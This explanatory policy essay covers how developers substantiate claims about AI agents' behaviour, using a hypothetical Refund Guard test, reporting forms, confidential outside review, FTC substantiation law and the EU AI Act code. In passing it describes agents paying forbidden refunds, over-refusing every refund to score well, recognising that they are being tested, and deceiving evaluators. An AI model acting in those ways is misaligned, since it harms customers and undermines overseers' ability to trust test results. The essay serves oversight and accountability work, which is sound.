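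The published claim is false, because 43 forbidden refunds got through. The test does support the narrower claim that Refund Guard reduced forbidden refunds. But the interval for the reduction extends below 5 points, so the test doesn't show whether the reduction is large enough to matter to the buyer.

The row on side effects is needed because an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score on the 400 main requests. The figures show no sign of this, although 200 requests are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

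Readers can calculate the worst case only because the company reported the discarded runs. In the worst case, the agent would have paid the refund with Refund Guard and refused it with the placebo on all nine requests. Refund Guard would still have helped in that case. If the company had dropped 60 requests instead of nine, the worst case could have reversed the result.

A claim that an agent never does something needs a few more rows, which would also fill part of the gap in OpenAI's guidance. The developer should give the number of separate scenarios and the rate of misconduct in each, and confirm that the agent had the opportunity to misbehave. If there were no incidents, the developer should give the highest rate that the test cannot rule out. The developer should also report how often the agent showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

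A reader who doesn't have time for the whole form can ask three questions that Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, recommends to policymakers. What exactly is the developer claiming? What did the developer test? What evidence shows that the test supports the claim?

### The costs of publishing more

The form costs little to fill in, but the experiment may be expensive. At 50 cents a run, the Refund Guard test would cost $600. Kirgis and colleagues allowed an agent $3,000 in model use for one research project, so 100 such runs could cost $300,000. Developers of agents for long projects will often be able to afford only a few runs, so their margin of error will be wide and their claims should be modest.

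Publishing the records lets other researchers answer new questions without repeating the runs. Masters and colleagues, for example, reanalysed public records from teams of agents and found that the median failed run used about seven times as many tokens as the median successful one.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. *Don't Trust the Process* notes that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit outsiders' access to their systems. Some of these concerns are reasonable, since a harness's prompts may be much of what a company sells. A company can partly solve the problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept such a hash in their scoring scheme. The hash does not reveal the prompt, but an auditor who later sees the prompt can use the hash to confirm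 that it is the one the company tested.

Some records, such as a full transcript of an agent breaking into a computer system, could help criminals as well as auditors. Publishing a benchmark's questions can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on them and then score well from memory. To address both problems, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, so that readers can judge what the test measures while the rest stays private.

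Developers can show sensitive details that they leave out of a report to an outside reviewer in confidence. Reed and colleagues count a withheld item as reported if a third party has vouched for it. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' written reasoning, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk report. But such reviews are still rare for agents. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three of the 30 agents in their index.

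Confidential review only partly solves the problem because the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement. For example, readers of METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The reviewer may also depend on the developer for future access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company.

Developers can reduce the damage by stating exactly what they withheld and why, as rollout cards require. If a company says it withheld 12 of 300 runs, readers can work out the worst case, as with the discarded Refund Guard runs. They can't do this if the company doesn't say how much evidence it withheld, or if it withholds the reasoning behind a judgement.

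### Who can compel a developer to produce evidence

All of these proposals are voluntary, but US advertising law already requires companies to have evidence for many of their claims. In a policy statement from the 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, said that a company must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective product claim before publishing it. This applies to claims that an advertisement implies as well as those it states.

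How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the company needs at least the level of proof the advertisement claims. For claims about a product's health benefits or safety features, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence from qualified people using accepted methods. The notice doesn't mention AI agents, so it is unclear whether a promise that an agent asks before deleting files would count as a claim about a safety feature.

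The timing of the test also matters. If the seller of Refund Guard had advertised the 8-point reduction in March and tested it only in June, it could have broken the law even if the test had confirmed the claim. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to sue or how strict an order should be, but that evidence doesn't excuse the company for having had none when it advertised.

The rule is much less useful to customers who want to see the evidence, because a company must have the evidence but doesn't have to publish it. The FTC normally asks for it in private and rarely makes an investigation public before the investigation ends.

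In August 2025, the FTC (2025) sued Air AI and its owners over what it called deceptive marketing. Air AI sold "conversational AI", business coaching and licences to resell its services. The complaint alleges that the company and its owners advertised that the product could replace human customer-service staff and that buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. It also describes sales pitches about recouping investments of up to $100,000.

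The parties settled in March 2026, according to MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026). The FTC announced a proposed order with an $18 million judgment, but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They were to pay $50,000. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making claims about earnings without adequate evidence. It would become legally binding once a judge signed it.

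The case gives little guidance on how much evidence a company needs for a claim about an agent's behaviour. Most of the charges concerned promised earnings and refunds, though they also included misrepresenting the performance of Air AI's services. The parties settled, so no court had to decide what kind of test would show that an agent can replace human staff.

The FTC has since turned to the largest developers, subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 for information about possible violations of consumer-protection law. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The agency could use these documents to compare what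 the companies advertised with what they knew. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an outside reviewer.

Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC is in effect setting a standard for records. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Solozobov looks for some of the same records. But this is a commentator's reading of a speech, not a rule, and the agency's approach can change. Under Ferguson, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because it considered the order a burden on innovation.

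The European Union sets testing requirements directly, but mainly for models. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. Companies that don't follow the code have to prove their compliance another way.

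The code requires companies to use the best available methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to guard against deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The tools and computing budget must match both the model's expected use and what people misusing it would have. This is close to OpenAI's advice on testing capabilities.

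The code also requires independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions: a company doesn't need them if it can show that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal while there are few qualified evaluators.

According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission's power to demand information and access to models was due to begin on 2 August 2026. But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers providers of models that pose systemic risks, not AI systems built with those models. It generally would not apply to a company that sells an agent running on another firm's model, so it would not require evidence for a claim like the one about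 Refund Guard.

Any regulator that obtains such evidence also needs people who can judge it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the expertise to check what companies disclose about training data. Checking an agent experiment takes different skills but is not obviously easier.

A business customer can ask for evidence without waiting for a regulator. It can make the completed form a condition of the contract and reserve the right to rerun a random sample of the tasks. A large bank could probably insist on this, but a small shop would have to rely on tests that others publish.
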